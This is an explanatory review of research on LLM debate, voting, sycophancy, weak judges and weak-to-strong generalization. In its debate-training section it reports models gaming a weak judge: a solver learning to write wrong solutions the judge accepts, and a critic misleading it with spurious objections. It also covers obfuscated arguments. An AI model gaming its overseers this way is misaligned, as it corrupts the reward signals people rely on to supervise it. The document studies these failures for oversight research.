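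| Model | One copy | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 3 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds | Vote on first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 | 72.4 |

Qwen's result depends heavily on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, both methods scored about 73%. When arithmetic is excluded, Llama's vote still scored 2.5 points higher than debate. With three copies of GPT-4, voting and debate differed little on four sets.

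Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how researchers extract answers from the models' text. On GSM8K, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% with an extraction method from earlier work. When Choi and colleagues told the models to put their final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some of the advantage that earlier studies reported for debate may therefore have come from misread answers.

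Choi and colleagues explain the strength of voting with the belief model described earlier, in which reading a copy's answer doesn't change a model's accuracy on average. The model's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. The belief is like a bag of balls, green for the right answer and red for a wrong one. The model answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. When it reads a peer's answer, it adds a ball of the matching colour.

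Suppose a model and its copy each have 6 green balls and 4 red ones. The copy gives the right answer 60% of the time, which raises the model's share of green balls to 7 in 11, or 63.6%. Otherwise the share falls to 6 in 11, or 54.5%. On average, the share is

0.6 × 63.6% + 0.4 × 54.5% = 60%,

exactly where it started.

If five independent copies of a model are each right 60% of the time on a two-option question, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. Discussion before the vote can make it less accurate, because models that read the same answers are swayed in the same direction and their votes become more alike.

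With unequal models, the same process makes the strong model less accurate and the weak one more accurate. Suppose the strong model's bag holds 9 green balls and 1 red, and the weak model's holds 6 green and 4 red. After they read each other's answers, the strong model's expected share of green falls from 90% to 87.3% and the weak model's rises from 60% to 62.7%, so their average stays at 75%. Choi and colleagues prove that the group's pooled belief stays constant in expectation if every model reads all the others and all the bags hold the same number of balls.

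The result changes if the strong model holds its belief more firmly. With 90 green balls and 10 red, it is still right 90% of the time, but reading the weak model's answer lowers its share of green balls only to 89.7%. The weak model gains as much as before, so their average rises to 76.2%. According to this theory, a mixed pair benefits from discussion when the stronger model is harder to persuade than the weaker one, although the stronger model still loses a little.

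The theory leaves out the quality of arguments, since a model adds one ball whether the peer's reasoning is sound or absurd. A model that could tell the difference would add more balls for good arguments and become more accurate. The published averages also show losses that a martingale doesn't predict, although Choi and colleagues call the averages essentially flat. On formal logic, the Qwen copies' average accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. On arithmetic, they averaged 54.0% in the first recorded round of debate, compared with 81.4% for a copy working alone.

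Choi and colleagues also tested debate without wrongful flips. They used the answer key to lock each answer once it was right, while letting wrong answers change. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 83%, compared with 71% for ordinary debate and 77% for the vote. Debate could therefore improve on voting if models could recognise which answers to protect.

The two practical versions used the majority answer in place of the answer key. In one, a copy kept its answer if that answer matched the previous round's majority. In the other, a copy adopted the majority's answer with a probability of 30%. Both did better than ordinary debate on average, but neither beat the vote. Both would also work poorly for models of unequal strength. If two weaker models agreed with each other against a stronger one, the first rule would not protect the stronger model's answer, and the second would sometimes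 make it switch without any argument. All these tests used copies of one model, sometimes with different roles such as doctor or lawyer.

### Mixed teams against votes by the same models

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, made the comparison with unequal models. They sorted 19 open models, the largest with 109 billion parameters, into strong, middle and weak groups by solo accuracy. They then formed 80 teams of three different models. Each team debated each question for three rounds, producing nine answers. In the control, each of the three models answered three times without discussion, and the final answer was the majority choice among the nine.

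Across two maths sets, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. The difference of one point is small but statistically clear, and it was almost the same on a second sample of questions. It varied with the make-up of the team:

| Team | Debate | Vote by the same models |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong | 93.7 | 93.2 |
| Two strong, one weak | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| One of each | 90.6 | 90.9 |
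| One strong, two weak | 87.4 | 89.3 |
| One middle, two weak | 80.8 | 83.7 |
| Three weak | 75.6 | 76.7 |

Only the first and fifth differences in this table are statistically clear. The loss of 1.9 points for a strong model with two weak ones is suggestive, but each row covers only eight teams.

The debates lost even though they repaired more answers than they spoiled. Helpful changes made up 7.6% of all the cases in which a model answered a question, and harmful ones 4.0%. In a separate test of ten mixed teams, a vote on three first answers scored 84.6%, and one exchange raised this to 87.2%. Discussion therefore improved on the team's first answers, but adding six more independent answers instead helped at least as much. It also used fewer tokens, because debating models have to reread one another's work. In the comparison with copies of one model, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens.

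Further exchanges added almost nothing for the ten teams, and accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 81.0% after one exchange to 78.6% after four. Ferreira and colleagues pool all team members' changes, so their figures don't show how often the strongest member gave up a right answer.

They also found a fault that can look like wrongful yielding. In long debates, the transcript sometimes filled a model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. The model then returned an empty answer, which counted as wrong. In debates between copies of the same model, fixing this reduced debate's deficit against voting from 1.8 points to 0.1. Studies should therefore check whether the answers a model appears to abandon are actually missing.

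### Weighting votes by accuracy or confidence

A plain vote lets two weak models overrule a strong one. Ferreira and colleagues reduced this problem by weighting each model's vote according to its solo accuracy on the task. Weighting increased the vote's lead over debate from 1.0 to 1.35 points for the teams of three, and from 2.2 to 3.4 points for teams that combined two copies of one model with one copy of another. The weights also worked on new questions.

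The formula for weighting votes must account for the number of options. A model with 40% accuracy on four-option questions is well above the 25% expected from guessing. The two-option formula, ln(p/(1 − p)), gives it a weight of −0.41, so its vote counts against the answer it chose. The four-option formula gives it a weight of 0.69. When Ferreira and colleagues used the two-option formula on all their tasks, the weighted vote did worse than an unweighted one.

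If models are weighted by measured accuracy, a model's weight is fixed across questions. Weighting by stated confidence could in principle work better, because a strong model could get less weight when it is guessing. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) says an earlier method, ReConcile, improved reasoning accuracy through confidence-weighted votes among different models.

The method fails if weak models are overconfident. Suppose the strong model in the four-option example correctly reports 90% confidence, while the weak one reports 95% but is right only 60% of the time. Their weights would be

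- strong model: ln(3 × 0.90/0.10) = 3.30
- weak model: ln(3 × 0.95/0.05) = 4.04

The weak model's answer should have a weight of 1.50. Instead, it alone overrides the strong model's answer, which is six times as likely to be right. The group therefore rejects the strong model's answer even though the strong model didn't change it.

The exam-question debates described earlier showed that small models can be this overconfident. A developer could correct for this by measuring how often a model is right when it reports 95%. But if the model reports 95% on nearly every question, the corrected figure will be close to its overall accuracy, and asking for its confidence will add little information.

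Another option is to weight votes by the quality of the reasoning. Sela had seven small models rank policy options from assigned points of view, such as a focus on security, and a stronger model scored how well each one's reasoning fitted its role. Weighting votes by these scores made the vote less concentrated on a single option in one scenario and slightly more concentrated in the other, because the highest-scoring models there favoured the same option. The slight increase could be chance. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether this weighting protects correct answers.

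### Warning models about sycophantic peers

In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) told models how readily each of their peers agreed with users. They used six models, ranging from Llama-3B to Qwen-32B. A user claimed that a certain option was the answer to an MMLU question, and each model said whether the claim was correct. The models then read one another's verdicts and could revise their own over several rounds.

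Before the discussion, the researchers measured each model's sycophancy on separate questions. They counted how often the model endorsed the user's option even though it had chosen a different one when asked neutrally. During the discussion, each model saw its peers labelled on a four-step scale from least to very sycophantic.

The sycophancy labels raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points. Accuracy rose during the discussion when models had the labels, instead of falling as it did without them. Llama-3B gained the most, 22 points, while Qwen-7B had no statistically clear gain. Kasprova and colleagues report that the sycophancy labels also did better overall than random labels or labels based on accuracy, so the improvement probably wasn't just a response to being warned.

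However, the user was wrong every time, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore can't show whether the labels also made models reject correct claims. The large gain for the smallest model suggests that some of the benefit came from weak models following better peers rather than from strong models resisting weak ones.

The sycophancy score has a related weakness. It doesn't require the correct answer, which Kasprova and colleagues present as an advantage, but it does require a user who is known to be wrong. If the user might be right, the score would count a model that accepted a valid correction as sycophantic. Its peers would then learn to give less weight to a model that had correctly changed its answer.

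### Requiring counterarguments before conceding

Debate rules can also restrict when a model may concede. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Compounding Failures in Agentic Persuasion via Taxonomic Strategy Retrieval*, Ayromlou, Sehgal and Narayana (2026) had one model defend an opinion while another tried to change its mind over as many as 20 rounds. The defender had to write down possible countermoves before conceding, and a separate rule blocked it from conceding too early. They write that without strict constraints, models comply by default, which makes such debates useless as a test of persuasion.

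In their experiments, weaker persuaders won 70.5% of debates against stronger defenders, and 78.5% when they could draw on argument patterns from successful human debates, so the rules didn't make the stronger models impossible to persuade. In every round, the defender also rated how convinced it was from 1 to 10 and shared the rating with the persuader, which would have helped the persuader find arguments that worked.

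These win rates compare different aids for the persuader, so they don't measure the effect of the concession rules. The topics were matters of opinion, so a concession can't be counted as a wrongful flip or a correction. To find out whether the rules help, researchers would need to run the same debates with and without them, using questions with known answers, and count wrongful flips and corrections.

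A rule that only makes conceding harder is likely to also block some valid corrections, especially if the model is good at inventing objections. Requiring the model to check both answers in the same way would avoid this bias. In the party-venue problem, trying both 10 and 8 in the price formulas would lead the strong model to keep its answer of 10, or to switch to 10 if it had started with 8.

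## What does this mean for debates judged by a weaker model?

In peer debate, a stronger model can drop a correct answer without anyone outside the discussion noticing. A debate before a judge should keep both answers in view. Researchers study such debates as a way for people or weaker models to supervise systems more capable than themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models to debate as a game. Two debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

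The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one of its examples, Alice states how many primes there are below a million. The judge can test one number but has no time to test them all, so Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. If all of Alice's counts are correct, Bob has no wrong count to point to.

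The judge reaches the right verdict only if Bob objects. If he accepts a false total, the debate never reaches a number the judge can test. The rules therefore penalize yielding. In another example, the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice can answer that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, but if she switches to Hawaii, she should lose because she has given up on Alaska.

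Many arguments don't divide as neatly as a range of numbers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020. A debater defending a wrong answer can build a long, complicated argument that an honest opponent can't rebut briefly. Honest debaters also make mistakes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that even its strong human debaters sometimes misread the story they were arguing about.

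### When debaters choose their own answers

Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose what to defend, and both may choose the same answer. This means that nobody has to lie, but it also gives a debater a way to drop a correct answer before the debate begins. Suppose A is correct, the judge leans towards B, and a debater defending A against B wins 40% of the time. If both debaters defend the same answer, each wins half the time. These are Alice's chances of winning:

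| | Bob defends A | Bob defends B |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice defends A** | 50% | 40% |
| **Alice defends B** | 60% | 50% |

Alice does better defending B whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. So both defend B, the wrong answer, and neither argues against it. If A beat B 60% of the time, both would defend A. Letting debaters choose their sides therefore makes the judge more accurate when the truth wins more than half of direct contests, and less accurate when it doesn't. With assigned sides, the judge in this example would still be wrong 60% of the time, but one debater would argue for A.

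Irving and colleagues worried about judges of this kind, because people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Among other remedies, they suggested a majority vote of several judges.

In the experiment in "AI safety via debate", two players saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing its pixels to a judge, a small image classifier. One player was assigned to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. The honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar. Holding debaters to a stated position can therefore help the judge even when neither debater is inclined to yield. The players were search algorithms, so we can't tell from this experiment whether language models would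 keep to their positions.

### What assigned sides prevent

Most later experiments with language models assign each debater an answer. A debater then can't openly adopt its opponent's answer, but it may still stop defending its own. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, debated scientific and technological developments. The researchers required every argument to fit the debater's general position because they were concerned that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards a shared view and express it in different words. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists as a limitation its assumption that both debaters faithfully take part in an adversarial debate.

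The debaters in these experiments are also usually copies of one model, and the weaker party is the judge. The results show how well a weak judge follows strong debaters, but they give little evidence about whether a strong debater would give way to a weak opponent. That risk is mostly inferred from peer debate.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it for three rounds. The judge never saw the story, but a tool confirmed which of the debaters' quotations came from it. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions. The table gives the judges' accuracy in per cent.

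| Help for the judge | Model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed well over half of the gap. On this task, debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, as the 2018 proposal assumed. More persuasive debaters also made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

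The model judges lacked the story but were otherwise as capable as the debaters, so this does not test a judge that reasons less well. The verified quotations also matter because without them, Khan and colleagues note, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story to support it. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Assigning sides doesn't prevent a debater from arguing weakly.

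### Judges that reason less well

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before four judges, including much weaker models. When only the debaters could read a source article, every judge except the weakest, Gemma-7B, was more accurate after a debate than when answering alone.

Other tasks, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, had no hidden article, so the debaters' advantage had to come from ability. Debate beat consultancy there too, but it was not reliably better than letting the judge answer alone:

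| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Less accurate |

The researchers suggest that Gemma-7B was too weak to learn much from the debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no ability gap between judge and debaters. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the judges closest to the intended use, and debate helped them slightly at best.

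The team also read 12 logic debates in which the Gemini 1.5 Pro judge chose wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. A debater can therefore defend a correct answer properly and still lose, so preventing wrongful yielding doesn't help if the judge can't follow the defence.

### Letting a model argue for its own answer

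In ordinary use, a model would normally argue for its own answer. To approximate this, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues looked separately at debates in which one debater, the protagonist, defended the answer the same model gave when asked directly. They did the same for consultancy. On the tasks without a hidden article, the model's own answer was right 84% of the time.

Judges in consultancy were about equally likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. Accuracy can hide this difference, as an example with invented acceptance rates shows. Take 100 questions on which the model is right 84 times:

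| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 90% | 90% | 77.2% |
| Debate | 80% | 40% | 76.8% |

The two judges are almost equally accurate. But if their verdicts were used as rewards in training, consultancy would reward right and wrong answers equally often, while debate would reward right answers twice as often as wrong ones. Overall accuracy therefore isn't enough to choose between the two methods.

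The protagonist still had no chance to yield in these debates. The researchers reused debates with assigned sides and identified the protagonist afterwards, and its opponent always defended the other answer. Kenton and colleagues leave for future work a version in which both debaters choose freely and may pick the same answer. That version would be closer to the 2018 proposal, but it would also bring back the risk that both debaters settle on an answer the judge prefers.

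### When the judge already has a view

A stronger debater might drop a correct answer because the judge disagrees, rather than its opponent. Assistants often give up right answers when a user objects, so debaters may do the same if the judge states an opinion. Debaters with assigned sides can't switch answers, so the judge's opinion can only change how they argue. Khan and colleagues let human judges comment and ask questions during some debates, and the judges were as accurate as when they only read the finished transcript. This is mild evidence that hearing from the judge does no harm when debaters can't change sides.

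*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* avoided the problem by hiding the judges' opinions from the debaters. About half the judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it. The results for model judges were mixed. Without an assigned starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

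The study also had judges discuss the case with one another, which reintroduces peer debate at the judging stage. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of diverse judges. Discussion did not significantly improve the accuracy of model panels, so a developer who wants several model judges has little reason to let them confer.

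### Competition, consensus and collaboration

In some debate methods, the debaters try to reach agreement. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* compares this approach with competition, using pairs of models that look for errors in GPT-4's answers. In the competitive version, one debater tries to convince a judge that an answer contains an error, and the other tries to convince the judge that it doesn't. In the consensus version, both revise their verdicts towards agreement.

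Competition can fail because persuasive claims cost nothing to make. A judge should change its odds that an error exists by this factor:

P(argument, if there is an error) / P(argument, if there is no error)

If a debater confidently claims an error in 95% of cases whether or not there is one, the claim multiplies the odds of an error by 1, so the judge learns nothing from it. If the debater can quote a real contradiction in 60% of faulty answers and 10% of sound ones, a quoted contradiction multiplies those odds by 6. The paper proves that competition alone can't guarantee arguments that help the judge tell faulty answers from sound ones. This worst-case result is compatible with the gains Khan and colleagues found when judges could rely on verified quotations. In the error-detection debates, by contrast, competing models often misrepresented the task's requirements or made overconfident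 claims.

Consensus loses information in a different way, because the agreed verdict omits any objection a model has dropped. When the two models initially disagreed, their consensus depended little on which of them was right. Their joint score was close to the average of their separate scores, which the paper attributes to stronger models abandoning correct judgements. These results come from peer debate, so it is only an inference that a strong debater would also give way when a judge can read its original objection.

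In collaborative debate, the proposed alternative, each debater is still assigned a verdict to defend. But each debater is also told to test both verdicts, support its claims with quotations, adopt its opponent's valid points and name a possible weakness in its own case. The debater ends with a final verdict and a confidence rating, so it can concede, but the judge sees the concession and the arguments that came before it.

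The paper scores each method by F2, which combines precision (the share of reported errors that are real) and recall (the share of real errors found), with more weight on recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The table gives the average over three tasks, multiplied by 100. When there was a judge, it used the first model in the pair.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
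|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Consensus beat the better model only when the two models were about equally good at the task. Collaborative debate scored highest of the three methods for every pair, though it did no better than GPT-4o-mini alone when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and had a weaker partner.

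These scores are a poor guide to whether the judge could tell faulty answers from sound ones. About 62% of the GPT-4 answers contained errors, so a program that marked every answer as faulty would have perfect recall and an average F2 of about 89, higher than anything in the table. With equal weight on precision and recall, the program would score about 77, which is within collaborative debate's range of 74 to 78. Some of collaborative debate's lead over competitive debate may therefore come from reporting errors more readily. However, an independent rater found that collaborative debaters made the largest share of well-supported claims in disputed cases.

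The formal argument for collaboration also depends on generous assumptions. It assumes that collaborative debaters want to inform the judge, which instructions in a prompt cannot guarantee. It also compares the worst stable outcome of competition with the best stable outcomes of consensus and collaboration.

Only one of the paper's tests used a separate, weaker judge. Mistral-7B judged debates between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, scoring 74.4 when they were collaborative and 53.2 when they were competitive. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 alone. Without a score for Mistral-7B alone on these answers, we can't tell whether either kind of debate helped it.

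### Training debaters to win

The experiments so far prompted existing models to debate, whereas the 2018 proposal was to train them on the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model this way on competition-style mathematics problems. The model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own and was not trained during the experiment.

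Nobody assigned Alice an answer, and one version of Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward discouraged this. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. He therefore received nothing if he confirmed a correct solution and all eight votes went to Alice, but 0.25 if a misleading criticism won him two votes. A debater trained this way has a reason never to yield, even when its opponent is right.

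In early runs, Bob's criticisms grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers restored the balance by limiting him to 150 words. With that limit, debate training reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only Alice's solution and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the rewards. More importantly, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer when Bob took part. Without him, Alice learned later in training to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and her accuracy fell.

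Kenton and colleagues contrast this with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training also made the solver more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. The danger in both studies was a critic that objected too much. Debaters trained to win are therefore less likely to yield wrongly than the prompted models in peer debates. However, Alice and Bob were the same model, so the 2026 experiment did not test a stronger debater against a weaker one.

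## What does this mean for training strong models on weak supervision?

When a stronger debater is trained on a weak judge's verdicts, it can learn the judge's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this risk without debate in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained strong models on labels from a weaker model, which stood in for human supervisors, to see whether the strong models would learn the task or copy the errors.

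In the experiment, a small model first trains on correct labels and becomes the supervisor. The supervisor then labels new questions, making some mistakes, and a larger model, the student, trains on those labels. Finally, another copy of the larger model trains on correct labels, and its accuracy is the ceiling for what the student could be expected to reach. All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

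Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 90%. A student that reaches 75% has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 50% of the gap. A student that copied every label, errors included, would score 60% and recover nothing.

### What the students learned

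Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. The students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. Reward models perform this task in RLHF.

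The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors, agreeing with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised recovery by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

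How much a student copies its supervisor's errors also depends on how predictable they are. In a simplified test, Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. The student hardly improved on labels it could reproduce perfectly, but it became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, because they had no pattern to learn. People's errors are unlikely to be random, so the result for random errors is a poor guide to human supervision.

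A student can surpass its supervisor only by disagreeing with it. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that the student's improvement is measured by how far its predictions differ from the supervisor's labels. In practice, some of those disagreements are mistakes. On a two-option task, a student with 75% accuracy might disagree with a supervisor with 60% accuracy on 25 of 100 questions and be right on 20 of them. On the other five, it should have followed the supervisor's label.

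### Rewarding the student for its own confidence

Burns and colleagues wanted the student to learn what the supervisor intended without learning its mistakes. They therefore added an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for keeping its own confident predictions. A loss is a penalty that a model learns to reduce during training, and in this case it is

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own rounded prediction)

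CE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from the target. The student estimates the probability that a proposed answer is correct, and its rounded prediction is 1 if that probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Half of the proposed answers in these tasks were correct, so the researchers set the threshold to give half of each batch a 1. The weight α rises from 0 to 0.5 (0.75 for the largest students) over the first fifth of training.

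The two penalties together are equivalent to a single penalty with a blended target:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's rounded prediction

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 90% chance of being correct, while the student gives it 20%, which the confidence loss rounds to 0. Without this loss, training would pull the student towards 90%. With the loss and α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 90% = 22.5%, so the student's estimate barely changes. This stops the student from copying a mistake if the answer is wrong, but blocks a correction if it is right.

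Once α reaches 0.5, a supervisor that disagrees with the student's rounded prediction can't move the target past 50%, even if it is completely certain. The supervisor's labels still influence the student, because α starts at 0 and training on one question changes the student's predictions on others.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little or hurt performance when the two models were close in size, and on tasks where larger models do worse even with correct labels. The method of setting the threshold is also practical only for questions with a few fixed options.

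Later tests found much smaller effects. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used Alibaba's Qwen-7B to supervise Qwen-14B. Compared with training on the weak labels alone, the confidence loss raised accuracy by 0.2 points on one task, lowered it by 0.1 and 0.3 points on two others and made no difference on a fourth. Burns and colleagues' results suggest that the loss would help little when the models are so close in size. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found a slight improvement with small models from OpenAI's older GPT-2 series. It kept α at 0.2 because the loss can be unstable when each batch contains few examples.

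### Copying in training and yielding in discussion

A student that copies its supervisor's errors resembles a strong debater that yields to a weak one, since each gives a worse answer than it could have. But training changes the student's weights, so it may repeat the error on new questions when no supervisor is present. Yielding changes the debater's answer but not its weights, so in a new conversation it would start from its original answer.

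Larger students copied fewer errors in training, but this doesn't show that larger models yield less in debate. A model's flip rate in debate also doesn't predict how many wrong labels it would learn from. Yielding could affect training if a developer trained a model on the final answers from debates, because each wrong answer that a debater yielded to could become a label.

One of Burns and colleagues' tests is closer to a discussion. They added a sentence to every question, giving the supervisor's opinion on whether the answer was correct and asking for the student's view. The training label always agreed with the supervisor's opinion, so the student could do well in training by repeating it. The average recovery was 0.2%, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it was 4.6%, compared with about 80%.

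Training on weak labels can thus teach a strong model to defer to an opinion in its prompt. Training on rater approval may teach sycophancy in a similar way, but here the model learned to defer because the labels always matched the stated opinion. In an ordinary debate, nobody trains the stronger model to repeat what its peer has said.

### Using debate to improve the supervisor

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tests a way to improve the labels before the student learns from them. Two copies of Qwen-14B, the same strong model used as the student, argue for opposite answers to each question over three turns. A weaker Qwen-7B supervisor trains on correct labels with the debate transcript added to each question. The full method trains four of these supervisors, each on differently sampled debates, and averages their predictions to produce labels for the student.

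The tasks were science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), questions about everyday situations (CosmosQA) and human preferences between chatbot replies (AnthropicHH). These are the accuracies in per cent:

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor without debate | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Student, ordinary weak labels | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
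| Student, one supervisor with debate | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Student, four supervisors with different debates | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
| Ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

On all four tasks, the full method scored highest of the methods tested, but it gained at most 1.1 points over ordinary weak labels. The gains look larger as shares of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. On SciQ, that gap is only 3.4 points, so a gain of 1.1 points raises the share recovered from 44.1% to 76.5%. On AnthropicHH, the method recovered 70% of the gap, but this means little because even the ceiling is about chance level for a two-option task.

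One debate per question added no more than 0.2 points. Four supervisors trained on the same debates did little better, so most of the gain came from combining supervisors trained on different debates. With consultancy instead of debate, the student stayed within 0.2 points of its accuracy with ordinary weak labels. Longer debates didn't help, and accuracy fell after three turns.

Like most judged debates, the experiment assigns sides, so it tests how much a weak supervisor can learn from strong debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate outperformed other methods when the judge was above a capability threshold, so the supervisor may need a certain level of ability to benefit.

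A weaker judge may also need to see more of the argument. In the debate-training experiment with Alice and Bob, Kenton and colleagues tried a weakened judge, which could not reason before its verdict and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. When Alice could answer Bob's criticism, this judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer and Alice became more accurate. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, letting Alice answer did not help.

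### Weaker critics

Criticism from a weaker model is closer to peer debate, because the stronger model reads the criticism and then revises its own work. In *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), small critics checked a larger model's solutions to the MATH-500 competition problems. The larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, had solved 385 of the 500 problems before any criticism, and it revised only the solutions that the critic judged wrong.

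| Critic | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 8 | 12 | 381 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a critic | 35 | 10 | 410 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 37 | 5 | 417 |

The untrained critic made the 72B model slightly less accurate, while the trained critic made it more accurate. The model started with 385 correct answers and 115 wrong ones, so to break even it had to fix wrong answers at 3.3 times the rate at which it lost correct ones. With the untrained critic, it fixed 7.0% of its wrong answers and lost 3.1% of its correct ones, a ratio of 2.2. With the trained critic, it lost nearly as many correct answers (2.6%) but fixed more than four times as many wrong ones (30.4%), a ratio of about 12.

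The DeepSeek critic often wrote out the correct answer, despite instructions to stop at the first error. The 72B model could then copy the answer instead of repairing its own solution, so Yang and colleagues report this result separately.

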